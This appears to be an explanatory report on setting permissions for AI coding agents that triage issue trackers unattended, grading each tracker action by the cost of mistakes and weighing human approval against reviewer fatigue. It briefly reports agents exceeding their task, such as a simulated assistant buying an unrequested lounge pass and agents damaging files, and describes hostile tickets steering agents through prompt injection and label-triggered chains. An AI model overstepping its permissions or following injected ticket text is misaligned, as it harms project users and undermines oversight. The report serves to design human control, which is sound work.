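# How much an AI coding agent should do unattended on a project's issue tracker

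## What issue trackers, coding agents and autonomy levels are

An issue tracker is a shared system, such as GitHub Issues, Jira or Linear, where a software project records its bugs, requests and tasks. Each entry is a ticket (GitHub calls it an issue, Jira a work item), and the open tickets make up the project's backlog. A coding agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a shell, a code repository and the tracker's interface. Software teams increasingly let these agents work on the tracker overnight, unattended.

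For example, a timer starts an agent at 2 a.m. on a project that has received 40 new tickets since the previous evening. This is an unattended run, which means that a timer or an event starts it and no person watches while it acts. The agent triages each ticket by working out whether it is a bug or a request, whether it is valid, whether it repeats an older ticket, how urgent it is and who should handle it. One ticket reports a crash but gives no steps to reproduce it, so the agent opens the repository, reproduces the crash in a test environment and writes the steps into the ticket. Adding information to an existing ticket is called enrichment. The agent then puts a "bug" label on eleven tickets, asks four reporters for more detail and closes five tickets as duplicates. Each of these is a state change, an action that other people can see or that other software reacts to.

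Depending on what the team has allowed, the same agent running the same model can either make 20 changes to the tracker before the team opens it at nine, or leave the tracker as it was and list the 20 changes for someone to approve.

The makers of all three trackers now offer tools for this. Atlassian opened a beta test of agents in Jira on February 25, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Atlassian embeds agents into Jira and embraces MCP for third-party integrations* (2026). GitHub (2026) put its Agentic Workflows into public preview on June 11 and lists issue triage among their uses. Linear's *Introducing Loops* (2026), dated July 20, describes recurring agent jobs that start on a schedule or in response to an event.

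### How a shared backlog differs from a private coding session

A developer who runs a coding agent at her own desk has two protections. She can see what it is doing, and its changes stay in her copy of the code until she, and usually a colleague, agree to merge them. Issue trackers traditionally have no such review step. A label takes effect for everyone as soon as the agent applies it, and a closed ticket immediately drops off the list of open work.

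Other people use that list to plan their work. A release manager counts the open bugs before shipping, and an engineer may look only at tickets with her team's label, so the person who would have fixed a mislabeled ticket may not see it. Early mistakes also lead to later ones when nobody is there to catch them. If the agent wrongly decides at 2:05 that ticket 12 is the original report of a crash, it may spend the next ten minutes closing other tickets as duplicates.

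Almost anyone can open a ticket on a public project, so part of what the agent reads comes from strangers. Some of them may try prompt injection, which means planting text in the material an agent reads to get it to follow an outsider's instructions.

The least obvious difference is that a tracker can start other software. When someone assigns a Linear ticket to Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, the agent analyses the ticket, opens a draft pull request (a proposed code change), works in its own temporary environment and asks for a review at the end, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent for Linear is now generally available* (2026). Atlassian's *Your Jira board just got a new kind of teammate* explains that a team can set up a Jira board column so that any ticket dragged into it goes to a chosen agent. Atlassian's *Put AI teammates to work right inside Jira* lists some of the jobs that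 moving a ticket can start, including a coding task and a draft update to a customer. So a triage agent that moves a ticket into such a column may start a second agent on work that no person asked for.

### Scales of autonomy

Levels of automation predate language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles, introduced a scale of ten levels, with the computer doing more of the job at each one. In a 2020 paper at STS Roundtable, Ben Shneiderman recalls that Sheridan was surprised by how seriously people had taken the level descriptions. Shneiderman objects that a single scale can only represent situations in which more automation means less human control.

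Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four kinds of function: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. A system can automate each of them to a different degree. In the 2 a.m. run, the agent gathers information by reading the tickets, analyses it by noticing that two of them describe the same crash, decides to close the newer one, and then closes it. A team can let the agent do the first three, leave the closing to a person, and still save most of the labour. Parasuraman and his co-authors also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. The maintainer who used to sort tickets now checks the agent's sorting.

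The autonomy scale used most in current writing on AI agents comes from the University of Washington. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy. It also separates autonomy from agency, which for practical purposes is what the agent's tools allow it to do. An agent that runs unsupervised every night but can only add labels would have a great deal of autonomy and little agency.

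Their five levels take their names from the role left to the user. The tracker examples below are invented.

| Role in Feng and colleagues' scale | What the person does | On the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (level 1) | Plans and decides; the agent helps on request | A maintainer sorts the tickets herself and asks the agent whether one resembles an older report |
| Collaborator (level 2) | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | She takes the ten hardest tickets and gives the agent the other 30 |
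| Consultant (level 3) | Gives direction and preferences while the agent leads | The agent asks whether data loss outranks crashes, then sets priorities for all 40 |
| Approver (level 4) | Clears blockers and signs off consequential actions | The agent labels on its own but waits for a yes before closing anything |
| Observer (level 5) | Reads the logs; has an emergency off-switch and no other control | The agent labels, comments and closes, and the team can read what it did |

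*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares this scale with others that define levels by how much of a task the agent can perform, or by the agent's role instead of the user's. The user's role is more useful to someone granting permissions because it describes what a person will have to do.

Only the approver and observer roles suit an overnight run well, because the other roles need someone awake to talk to. Feng and colleagues think the risks of observer-level agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, with exceptions such as a closed environment where the agent's actions cannot reach the outside world. A public tracker is nearly the opposite of such an environment. They also ask how to keep approvers from rubber-stamping, and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to ask about. The second problem is easier on a tracker than in most places,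 because there are a limited number of actions one can take on a ticket and a team can list in advance which of them need approval.

Apache Magpie's *Lesson 9 — Agentic and autonomous work*, part of a course on using agents for software maintenance, describes four levels of autonomy. At the "supervised" level, a maintainer asks the agent to triage a single ticket and watches it do so. At "supervised in batches", she approves a plan once and the agent applies it to many items, pausing only when one does not fit. Magpie's example is drafting a changelog from 20 merged pull requests, but relabelling 20 old tickets under an agreed rule would work the same way. At "autonomous within a fence", the agent does the whole task within hard limits on what it can reach. An agent that requests missing details using only a tool for posting comments would be at this level. At the last level, "scheduled and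 unattended", a trigger starts the run with nobody present and a person reviews the result later. In one of the lesson's examples, which closely resembles the night described above, a sweep classifies 40 issues and proposes label changes, and a maintainer approves, skips or edits each one in the morning.

Near the end of this ladder, the lesson considers an agent that reviews pull requests every evening. If its comments stay as drafts that only the maintainer can see, the lesson puts it on the scheduled rung. If the comments go straight to contributors, the lesson puts it on the fence rung, one step closer to supervision. Oddly, this means the version that does less to the outside world counts as more autonomous. The rungs mostly record whether a person is present, but how bad a mistake on a tracker gets usually depends on whether anything takes effect before a person has looked.

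### Why one level for a whole agent is too coarse

A team that calls its agent "level 4" still does not know whether the agent may close a ticket. Anyone who spots a wrong label can correct it in a few seconds. If the agent wrongly closes a ticket, the project can lose a real bug report when the reporter gives up and nobody reads the closed tickets. The same agent may therefore be safe to trust with labelling tickets but not with closing them.

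Apache Magpie ends up in the same place in its exercises. In one scenario a well-tested triage agent has agreed with the maintainers 96% of the time over three months, and the sample answer lets it apply labels by itself. In another, a script closes tickets after 180 days of silence and nothing can reopen them automatically; there the answer is to have the script propose a list. (The lesson is not entirely consistent. Elsewhere it counts labels among the irreversible steps.)

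*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) gives an agent one of Feng's five levels and then scores it on twelve dimensions, including what it has authority to do, whether its actions can be undone, and its blast radius, meaning how much damage one wrong or hijacked run can do. A single high score puts the whole agent in the high-risk tier. This is reasonable for a risk officer ranking a hundred agents, because low scores elsewhere cannot offset one dangerous property, but it is less useful to a team with one agent. Public-facing harm alone earns the top score for blast radius, so on a literal reading an agent that only labels tickets on a public tracker could land in the same tier as one that also closes them, and the tier would not show which permission to take away.

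In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) describes six levels. The lowest is autocomplete. At the highest, a manager agent takes the backlog as input and assigns tickets to other agents, as in OpenAI's Symphony specification. Osmani argues that a single scale mixes up how far one agent goes alone with how many agents run at once, and that the maximum level for each task should depend on its risk and how easily it can be undone. Triage needs an even finer division, because one triage task includes both labelling issues and closing them.

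Linear's *Triage Intelligence* lets each team choose whether the tracker shows, hides or automatically applies its suggestions for a ticket's properties. According to Linear's *New to Product Intelligence* (2025), teams can also set rules for individual values, so a team can always accept the suggested team and assignee but automatically apply only particular labels, such as "bug".

Even permission to change only a ticket's assignee can be too broad. A colleague assigned a ticket at night will see it in the morning, but assigning it to Copilot starts a coding run that night. GitHub (2026) lists assigning to a user and assigning to an agent as separate operations in its workflows, and a team has good reason to give them separate permissions.

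### Three settings for each action

Each tracker action in this report has one of three settings. Under *propose*, the agent drafts the action and a person approves it before it takes effect. Under *act and report*, the agent acts immediately and a person reviews the action afterwards. Under *act without review*, the agent acts and nobody routinely checks the action, though someone may still find a mistake by chance.

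The team from the 2 a.m. example might set closing, and assigning tickets to coding agents, to propose. It might let the "bug" label run under act and report, so that someone skims the eleven new labels over coffee. Act without review would suit something like a fixed welcome message to newcomers. (Magpie's lesson is content to automate a greeting of that kind on first-time contributors' pull requests, given that the community has reviewed the text and the agent has a test case for injection attacks.)

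The settings match Feng's roles only roughly. Propose makes the person an approver for that one action, though the agent can leave the draft in a queue and carry on with the other 39 tickets. The other two settings both make her an observer, because the agent does not wait for her. Feng's scale does not separate these two, since it measures how involved the user is while the agent works. The difference matters a lot on a tracker, because a wrong label that someone sees at nine the same morning does much less harm than one that stays until a customer complains. A morning reviewer can also reverse individual changes, which an observer with only an off-switch cannot do.

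The preview that GitHub announced in July 2026 comes close to offering "propose" and "act and report" as settings. An agent can suggest a change, which waits in a panel on the ticket until someone accepts or declines it, or it can apply the change directly and record its reason for later reviewers to check. In a mixed mode, the agent rates its confidence in each change as high, medium or low. By default, high-confidence changes go through and the rest wait for approval, but administrators can move the threshold. These modes also cover closing tickets, so the agent might close one ticket outright and only suggest closing the next, depending on its confidence. A team that wants to see every closure beforehand has to tell the automation to suggest them all. An agent with permission to change issues can still skip the suggestion and apply the change itself, so GitHub describes approvals as a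 convenience and "not a security control".

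## Sorting tracker actions by what a mistake costs

To choose a setting for each action, a team first needs a list of the actions. On most trackers, an agent can read tickets, draft text privately, apply a label, set a priority, assign a ticket, comment, edit a description, create a ticket, merge duplicates, close a ticket and start coding work. With enough permission, it can also delete tickets.

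The team then grades each action by how bad a mistake would be. The grade depends mostly on whether someone can undo both the action and its effect, who sees it, whether the agent is speaking in a maintainer's name, whether the action triggers other software, and how many times it can happen in one night. The team can work this out on paper before the first run. How often the agent makes mistakes is a separate question, which needs measurement.

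Reading and private drafting are the easy cases because neither is a state change. Apache Magpie's *Principles of agentic interaction for open-source maintainers* (2026) defines state changes to include posting a list of proposals on a public tracking ticket, even if every item is only a suggestion.

### Undoing the action and undoing its effect

Trackers differ in how easily a deleted ticket can be recovered. Linear lets users undo a deletion with the keyboard or restore the ticket within 30 days, according to its *Delete and archive issues*. GitHub's *Deleting an issue* says that deletion is permanent and that collaborators aren't notified. Jira has no recycle bin, so recovering a deleted ticket requires a backup or a third-party app. An overnight triage job doesn't need to delete anything, so the simplest answer is to withhold permission to do so.

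Most other actions are easy to reverse, but reversing them doesn't undo all their effects. GitHub's *Hiding a comment* explains that deleting a comment leaves an entry in the ticket's timeline, visible to anyone who can read the repository. By the time someone deletes an agent's bad comment, the notifications have also gone out.

When an agent wrongly closes a bug report, the maintainers can reopen it with one click, but they are less likely to notice the mistake than the person who filed it. According to GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*, anyone with the "triage" role can reopen any ticket, but someone with only read access can reopen only the tickets they closed themselves. A reporter with only read access can only leave a comment asking for the report to be reopened, or file the bug again.

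Setting a ticket's priority too low does more harm than setting it too high. An engineer will look at a ticket marked too high and correct it, but nobody looks at one marked too low, so the error remains.

### Who sees it, and in whose name

GitHub automatically subscribes people to a ticket if they opened it, commented on it, closed it, received it as an assignment or saw their name mentioned in it, according to GitHub's *About notifications*. A new comment notifies all of them, plus anyone who watches the whole repository. A mention goes further, because it restarts notifications even for someone who had unsubscribed. An agent that tags three engineers to ask their opinion has signed all three up for the rest of the thread. Applying a label subscribes nobody, which makes it a quieter way to be wrong. (Jira administrators can change who gets an email about what, so a Jira team should check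 its own settings.)

GitHub's permission levels are a poor guide to how much harm a mistake can do. Anyone who can read a repository can open tickets and comment on them, which are among the noisiest things an agent can do, but labelling requires the triage role, which also allows closing tickets.

When an agent comments under a maintainer's account, readers can't tell its comments from the maintainer's own. Apache Magpie warns that after a public message, "There is no quiet rollback; only a louder correction." A separate, clearly named bot account removes much of the confusion over who is commenting, though a reporter who reads "we could not reproduce this" will probably still take it as the project's answer.

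Editing a reporter's description is worse in one respect, because the edited text still appears under the reporter's name. If the agent tidies up a rambling bug report and drops the version number, the engineer who picks up the ticket will assume the reporter never gave one.

### How many times in one night

On January 15, 2026, an automation on the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, kept applying a label that a second automation kept removing. According to a commenter in a Hacker News thread that frontpage reproduces, the second automation removed the label because it incorrectly identified the first as lacking permission to make the change. Each round added a comment, and one ticket collected more than 4,600 entries. The same thing happened on several other tickets that day. One commenter estimated that, with ten people subscribed, the ticket would have sent 46,000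 emails in under 24 hours, though another thought GitHub must batch them.

The comments were two fixed texts, so they probably came from ordinary automation and not a language model's bad judgement, which makes the incident more useful as a warning. One label and one polite comment would get a low grade on every other question, and the damage came entirely from repetition. Every write permission therefore needs a nightly cap, including the ones that look harmless.

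### Magpie's ordering and its four criteria

Apache Magpie's design principles order automation by how reversible it is and how much a mistake could affect. Read-only suggestions come first, then drafts that a person reviews, then state changes, and finally code merges, which are limited to narrow and reversible kinds of change. A project moves to the next stage only when the current one has produced evidence that the project is healthier, "not just faster".

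The order is sensible, but it doesn't help much with a tracker. Most of the hard choices are between labelling, commenting and closing, which all fall in the same stage because they are all state changes.

The four criteria in Apache Magpie's *Agentic and autonomous work* are more help. They keep a person on a step when

- the action is hard or impossible to undo;
- it involves security, legal or conduct judgement;
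- the agent's instructions are new and its tests don't yet cover the inputs it will meet;
- a wrong action costs more than the automation saves.

The third question is about the agent rather than the action, so its answer can change as testing improves. The fourth needs a small adjustment when choosing between "propose" and "act and report". The agent reads and analyses the ticket under either setting, so letting it act alone saves only the time a person would have spent approving the action.

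If an approval takes 20 seconds and a wrong label takes two minutes to fix, letting the agent label without approval saves time as long as fewer than one label in six is wrong. If a wrongly closed bug takes five hours to deal with when it resurfaces, closing without approval saves time only when fewer than one closure in 900 is wrong. Both examples use invented times and assume the approver would catch every mistake, which overstates how reliable approvers are. Apache Magpie's well-tested triage agent agrees with the maintainers on 96% of tickets, so it disagrees on about one in 25. That rate is low enough for labeling but far too high for closing.

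### Three hard cases

The first criterion still applies to closing stale tickets on GitHub. A team there can reopen a closed ticket, unlike in Apache Magpie's stale-ticket exercise, but the reporter can't reopen one the agent closed. The problem in an old ticket may also remain unfixed. Closing stale tickets should therefore start at propose, where a person can quickly approve a prepared list.

The second criterion decides how much an agent should do when rating the severity of a security report. Anyone on the team can correct a wrong rating, but if the agent rates a serious hole as minor, the team may leave it open for weeks, and correcting the rating later doesn't undo that exposure. In Apache Magpie, the agent may draft the rating, but the security team must approve it. The draft also has to stay private, because attackers who see a "security: critical" label on a public ticket know where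 to look. Apache Magpie's principles forbid copying severity scores, or even label changes, from a restricted tracker to a public page.

The fixed welcome message is an exception because Magpie's documents conflict on whether to automate it. The lesson supports automating it, partly because a comment is easy to delete. The principles require a person's approval, in every mode, for any message that people will read as if a maintainer wrote it, and they call sending one without approval impersonation. They also say that the stricter reading of a principle applies, so the project's own rules probably require approval for the welcome message.

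A team can avoid the conflict by posting the message from an account that is obviously a bot, so that it doesn't impersonate anyone. Because the text is fixed, an ordinary script can post it, which leaves no language model for a hostile ticket to hijack. Under these conditions, the script can run without review.

### When a label starts a coding agent

Suppose a team lets its unattended triage agent only apply labels, because a colleague can fix a wrong one in seconds. Later, another engineer adds a workflow that starts a coding agent whenever a ticket gets the label "ready-to-fix". The triage agent can now start code changes by applying that label, even though nobody has changed the agent or its permissions.

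Setups like this are common enough that GitHub documents them as a pattern. GitHub's *LabelOps* includes a trigger that treats a label as a one-time command and removes it once the workflow starts, so a maintainer who skims the labels at nine may see nothing unusual. In another example, an agent analyses a ticket and comments on it whenever someone applies "bug", "critical" or "security". With that workflow, the eleven "bug" labels from the overnight run could set off eleven more agent runs, each ending in a comment.

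Whether the chain runs depends on which credential the triage agent uses. GitHub gives each workflow a built-in token. A label applied with that token doesn't start other workflows, but one applied with a personal access token or a GitHub App's token starts every workflow that is waiting for it. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* gives an example of each, and the two differ only in the name of one secret. So a team could test its triage agent, see that nothing else runs, and then enable the chain months later by switching tokens for an unrelated reason.

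The coding agent's own workflow may provide a second barrier. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, Claude Code can run on any GitHub event, but it first checks that whoever triggered it has write access to the repository and isn't a bot. A team can choose to allow particular bots. These checks would stop a triage agent that has its own bot account, but not one that uses a maintainer's personal token, because GitHub then attributes the label to a human with write access.

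Strangers can sometimes apply labels. GitHub reserves labelling for people with the triage role, but a project can create a ticket template that attaches a label automatically, and anyone can use it. Opening a ticket from the template counts as a labelling event and can start a workflow.

Bitcoin Core had a template of this kind for its "good first issue" label. achow101 (2026), in *[rfc] Remove good first issues label and template*, found that regular contributors had opened only two of the six genuine tickets that used the template since the start of 2025. The label did harm by attracting low-quality AI-written pull requests from outside the project. After the project removed the label from many tickets in February, those tickets stopped receiving new pull requests of this sort, though achow101 said this might be a coincidence. The maintainers deleted the label in May.

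A label's grade should depend on what the label triggers. The agent may apply labels from a fixed list of those that trigger nothing, and GitHub's workflows support such a list directly. Any label that triggers an agent gets the same grade as starting that agent by hand. Whoever adds a label-triggered workflow also has to check whether the triage agent can apply that label.

The same goes for moving a ticket into a Jira column that hands it to an agent, and for assigning a ticket to Copilot. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* says the draft pull request appears within seconds of the assignment, so removing the assignment in the morning won't prevent the run. The code still must pass review before anyone merges it, so the usual result is a wasted run and wasted time for a reviewer. The worse possibility is that a hostile ticket has steered an agent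 that can write code.

### Default settings to start from

In the table, a low grade means that undoing the action removes almost all of its effects. Medium means people may be interrupted or misled before someone corrects the mistake, but the correction repairs most of the damage. High means the harm can remain after the correction. Each action gets the worst grade among its answers.

These defaults are deliberately cautious starting points that a team can revise using evidence from its own runs. Some projects already go further. GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) describes a workflow that labels tickets several times a day with no person involved. Any action that touches a security report starts at propose, regardless of the default in its row.

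| Action | What can remain after someone undoes it | Grade | Starting setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read tickets and code | Nothing, though a hostile ticket may steer the run | Low | Act without review |
| Draft in private | Nothing | Low | Act without review |
| Apply an inert label from a fixed list | Very little, if someone checks that morning | Low | Act and report |
| Post a fixed message from a bot account | A notification, with wording the team chose | Low | Act without review |
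| Raise a priority | An engineer's wasted look | Medium | Act and report |
| Lower a priority | A serious bug that waited | High | Propose |
| Assign a ticket to a person | A notification and some confusion | Medium | Act and report |
| Write a new comment | Emails, and a reporter who took it as the project's answer | High | Propose |
| Edit a reporter's description | Decisions based on altered evidence | High | Propose |
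| Create a ticket | Notifications to everyone watching, and time spent reading it | Medium, high in bulk | Propose |
| Merge duplicates | A separate bug that dropped out of sight | High | Propose |
| Close a ticket | A reporter who gave up | High | Propose |
| Start coding work by assignment, column or label | A finished run and a pull request to review | High | Propose |
| Delete a ticket | On GitHub and Jira, a permanent gap | High | Withhold the permission |

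## Deciding which actions need a person's approval first

Seven of the fourteen actions in the table above start at "propose". Apache Magpie would also put labels, priorities and assignments in that group, because its rules require a maintainer to approve every state change before it happens. GitHub, however, runs an agent on one of its own repositories that labels tickets without approval. The two practices reflect different assumptions about what approval is for and whether the person giving it still reads each proposal after dozens of tickets.

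### Confirming every change

RFC-AI-0004, Apache Magpie's published principles for maintainers' agents, defines a confirmation as a maintainer's explicit approval of one specific change during a session with the agent. A setting that approves every proposal of a certain type doesn't count. Neither does a message such as "will apply in 10 seconds unless cancelled", because the change would go through even if the maintainer had stepped away.

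So in the 2 a.m. run, the agent prepares its 20 changes but applies none of them until a maintainer approves them in the morning. She can approve them all at once, provided the agent has shown her every item and let her refuse individual ones. The agent must also show her the finished text of each comment, because approving a plan to write one isn't enough.

The main argument for this rule is about authority. A committer is someone a project trusts to change its code and records. An agent that triages 200 pull requests in ten minutes makes 200 state changes, and Apache Magpie argues that a committer who hasn't looked at each one has delegated her authority to a program. The other is the impersonation argument, and Apache Magpie makes no exception to it for an agent with a good record.

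Both arguments are persuasive when an agent comments under a maintainer's name, or closes an issue, which the reporter will take to mean that the project has finished with her bug. They are weaker when an account called triage-bot adds a "bug" label, because no person's name is attached to it. Committers also already approve thousands of future labels at once when they merge a script that labels every ticket containing the word "Windows". A defender of the rule could reply that committers can read the script first and know what it will do, but can't do the same with a language model.

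RFC-AI-0004 has one exception, which lets a project merge an agent's changes without a person's approval if they belong to a short list of routine types, such as formatting, licence headers and broken links. Security changes never qualify, every merge must be easy to revert, and the project must first complete a long trial in which people approve everything. Apache Magpie justifies the exception by saying that a person adds little by checking such changes.

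The same could be said of many labels, but the exception doesn't cover them. A project that follows the document exactly could therefore merge a formatting fix that nobody has read, yet still need a maintainer to approve the "documentation" label on the related ticket. One possible defence is that automated tests can check a formatting fix but not whether a ticket describes a real bug.

### Declaring the permitted writes in advance

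A team can give standing approval for a whole class of future actions instead of approving each one. For example, a written rule might let the agent apply any of twelve named labels, up to 40 times a night, and change nothing else. The agent then labels tickets without asking, and software outside the model blocks anything the rule doesn't allow.

GitHub's Auto-Triage workflow is an example of what this report calls "act and report". In outline, it runs on a schedule or in response to ticket events, and looks for tickets without labels. After each run it posts a table of every ticket it classified, with the labels it applied, its confidence and its reasons, so that a person can overrule it later.

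In GitHub's example run on May 29, 2026, the agent labelled two tickets in ten minutes. Both were reports that other automations had generated, and it labelled both as "automation". This shows that the workflow runs, but not how well it handles reports written by people, such as a long complaint from a frustrated user about a broken build.

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) makes the general case for this approach, proposing that routine work should proceed by itself inside a declared boundary. Human review should be available where a person's judgement would change how safe or useful the outcome is. Asking more often wastes time and can make reviews worse when requests become frequent or rushed.

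It is less clear how far this reasoning applies to an issue tracker, where most of what an agent does involves other people. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who lets an automated check approve the agent's actions in all his coding work except work that involves other teams. For that work, such as reviewing a colleague's pull request, he checks each item himself.

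Writing effective rules in advance is also hard. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as buying an unrequested $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused each action individually and blocked 59.6% of the unwanted ones. Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. That group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower.

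We can't infer much from Yan's poor result for standing rules about a team that commits to a firm list, because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came straight back to them. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 by hand and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The result does suggest that people given the chance to decide in advance will often put it off. A tracker policy that marks every action "ask" is per-item approval with extra paperwork.

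### The conflict within Apache Magpie's own documents

Apache Magpie doesn't apply its strict rule consistently. Its design principles rank avoiding prompt fatigue above security. Apache Magpie warns that by the hundredth needless prompt, the maintainer approves by reflex, so the confirmation no longer protects anything. Reading a ticket should therefore never trigger a prompt, and a bulk operation should require one clearly bounded request instead of dozens of confirmations.

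A single list with an "all" key partly satisfies both documents. The maintainer sees every item, as RFC-AI-0004 requires, and answers once. But if the list has 40 proposals, she may press "all" without reading every one.

Apache Magpie's training lesson goes further, letting the triage agent apply labels by itself after three months at 96% agreement. That is approval for a whole class of changes, which RFC-AI-0004 forbids, and the exception for merges doesn't apply. Since the project's stricter reading takes precedence, an adopter should probably keep approving each label. Still, the lesson shows that the rule is hard to defend for labels, even within the project that wrote it.

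### How closely people read what they approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, compared with the 93% reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high rate alone proves little, because most prompts are for harmless commands that should be approved. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, so they are willing to refuse when given something substantial to judge.

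To find out whether people would notice a bad approval prompt, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

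Anthropic had a reason to publish this, since it was replacing the prompts with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so a maintainer working on her own project would probably do better than 13.6%. The drop from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were equally low throughout. However, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

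In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 working developers about seven types of agent action, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. The type most often approved without close review, at 36%, was access to the internet, outside services and connected tools, which probably includes an agent's changes to a tracker.

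Telling people about past problems may not do much to make them review approvals more carefully. In the same survey, 70% of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. That adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more casually.

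*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that 47.7% of 107 practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, while 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The paper warns against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. That warning also applies to the 96% agreement figure. If the maintainers agreed by clicking yes on the agent's suggestions, the figure partly measures their fatigue. A fairer test would have them label some tickets before seeing the agent's answers.

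People also miss mistakes when they are looking for them. In a laboratory study reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants supervised a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that passed the visible tests. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met its requirements at four or five out of five.

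Participants' alertness also faded quickly. Right after a task the agent had visibly failed, they caught half of the hidden defects. When one correct task came in between, they caught one in eleven. The samples are small, but reviewing a morning list resembles the second case. A wrong closure marked "duplicate of ticket 12" seems plausible, and it may come after a dozen correct proposals.

The way a list presents its proposals can make this worse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions, a job similar to labelling tickets. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. If accepting a closure takes one click and refusing it requires a written reason, more wrong closures will get through.

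Prompts also fail when they don't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. Of those, 80 involved a user who had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved a prompt that showed a command without its effect. On a tracker, the prompt "close ticket 31 as a duplicate" has the same problem. Showing both crash reports side by side would at least let the maintainer compare them.

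Wu and colleagues offer some support for this. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in the code, were less likely to let through four of the seven types of action. But a better display doesn't guarantee better decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

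### When approval is worth its cost

A short calculation can settle many of these cases. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in a fraction *e* of the cases where it takes some action, and each mistake takes *C* minutes to deal with. A person who reviews every item spends *r* minutes on each and catches a fraction *d* of the mistakes.

Without approval, the average cost per item is *e* × *C*. With approval, it is *r* plus the cost of the mistakes that slip past, which is (1 − *d*) × *e* × *C*. Approval is cheaper when

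*d* × *e* × *C* > *r*

The left side is the trouble the reviewer prevents per item, and the right side is the time she spends preventing it. The break-even calculations in the previous section were the special case where she catches everything (*d* = 1).

Suppose the agent gets 4% of its labels wrong, a wrong label wastes two minutes, and an alert reviewer spends half a minute per item and catches 90% of mistakes. Approval then prevents 0.9 × 0.04 × 2 ≈ 0.07 minutes of wasted time per label but takes 0.5 minutes, so the agent should apply the label itself. Even a perfect reviewer would prevent only 0.08 minutes of waste.

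The calculation for closures differs only in the time lost to a mistake. If wrongly closing a valid bug wastes 120 minutes (a lower guess than the five hours used earlier), approval saves an average of 0.9 × 0.04 × 120 = 4.3 minutes for the same half minute of work, so the agent should propose closures and wait for approval.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contains a similar model, which it presents as conceptual, with no estimates from data. In the model's simplest form, a team should review every action if the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of a review, and otherwise review none. The model assumes that a review removes all of the harm, but the approval studies undermine that assumption.

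It also accounts for one unreviewed error causing others, which the short rule leaves out. With that effect included, people review about a fifth of actions in the paper's illustration, even when the harm per action is only a third of the cost of a review. When one wrong match between tickets leads to further wrong closures, the team should count them all in *C*.

Each action needs its own error rate, because an agent that matches the maintainers on 96% of labels may do much worse at spotting duplicates. The rule also uses averages, which can hide a rare disaster. This is one reason security reports stay at the "propose" level whatever the result of the calculation.

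The rule also doesn't settle the argument about impersonation. A message that wrongly appears to come from a maintainer misleads its reader even if every word is accurate. A team should therefore first decide whose name each action will appear under, and then apply the rule only to actions it would be comfortable having a bot perform.

### When the reviewer stops reading

The calculation for closures assumed a reviewer who catches 90% of mistakes, which is better than people managed in any of the experiments above. If fatigue lowers her catch rate to 10%, approval prevents only 0.1 × 0.04 × 120 = 0.48 minutes of trouble per closure. That is slightly less than the half minute approval takes, so it no longer saves time.

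The table applies the measured catch rates to the same hypothetical ticket closure. None of the studies involved tickets, so these rates are only a rough guide. The half minute is also too low for some of them, since participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent several minutes on each task.

| Share of mistakes caught | Where the figure comes from | Minutes of trouble prevented per closure | Worth half a minute? |
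|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Invented: an alert reviewer | 4.3 | Yes |
| 60% | Yan: people approving 18 actions one by one | 2.9 | Yes |
| 39% | Dissanayake and colleagues: hidden defects in code | 1.9 | Yes |
| 14% | Anthropic: dangerous commands, all testers | 0.65 | Barely |
| 10% | Invented: a tired reviewer | 0.48 | No |
| 5% | Anthropic: dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts | 0.24 | No |

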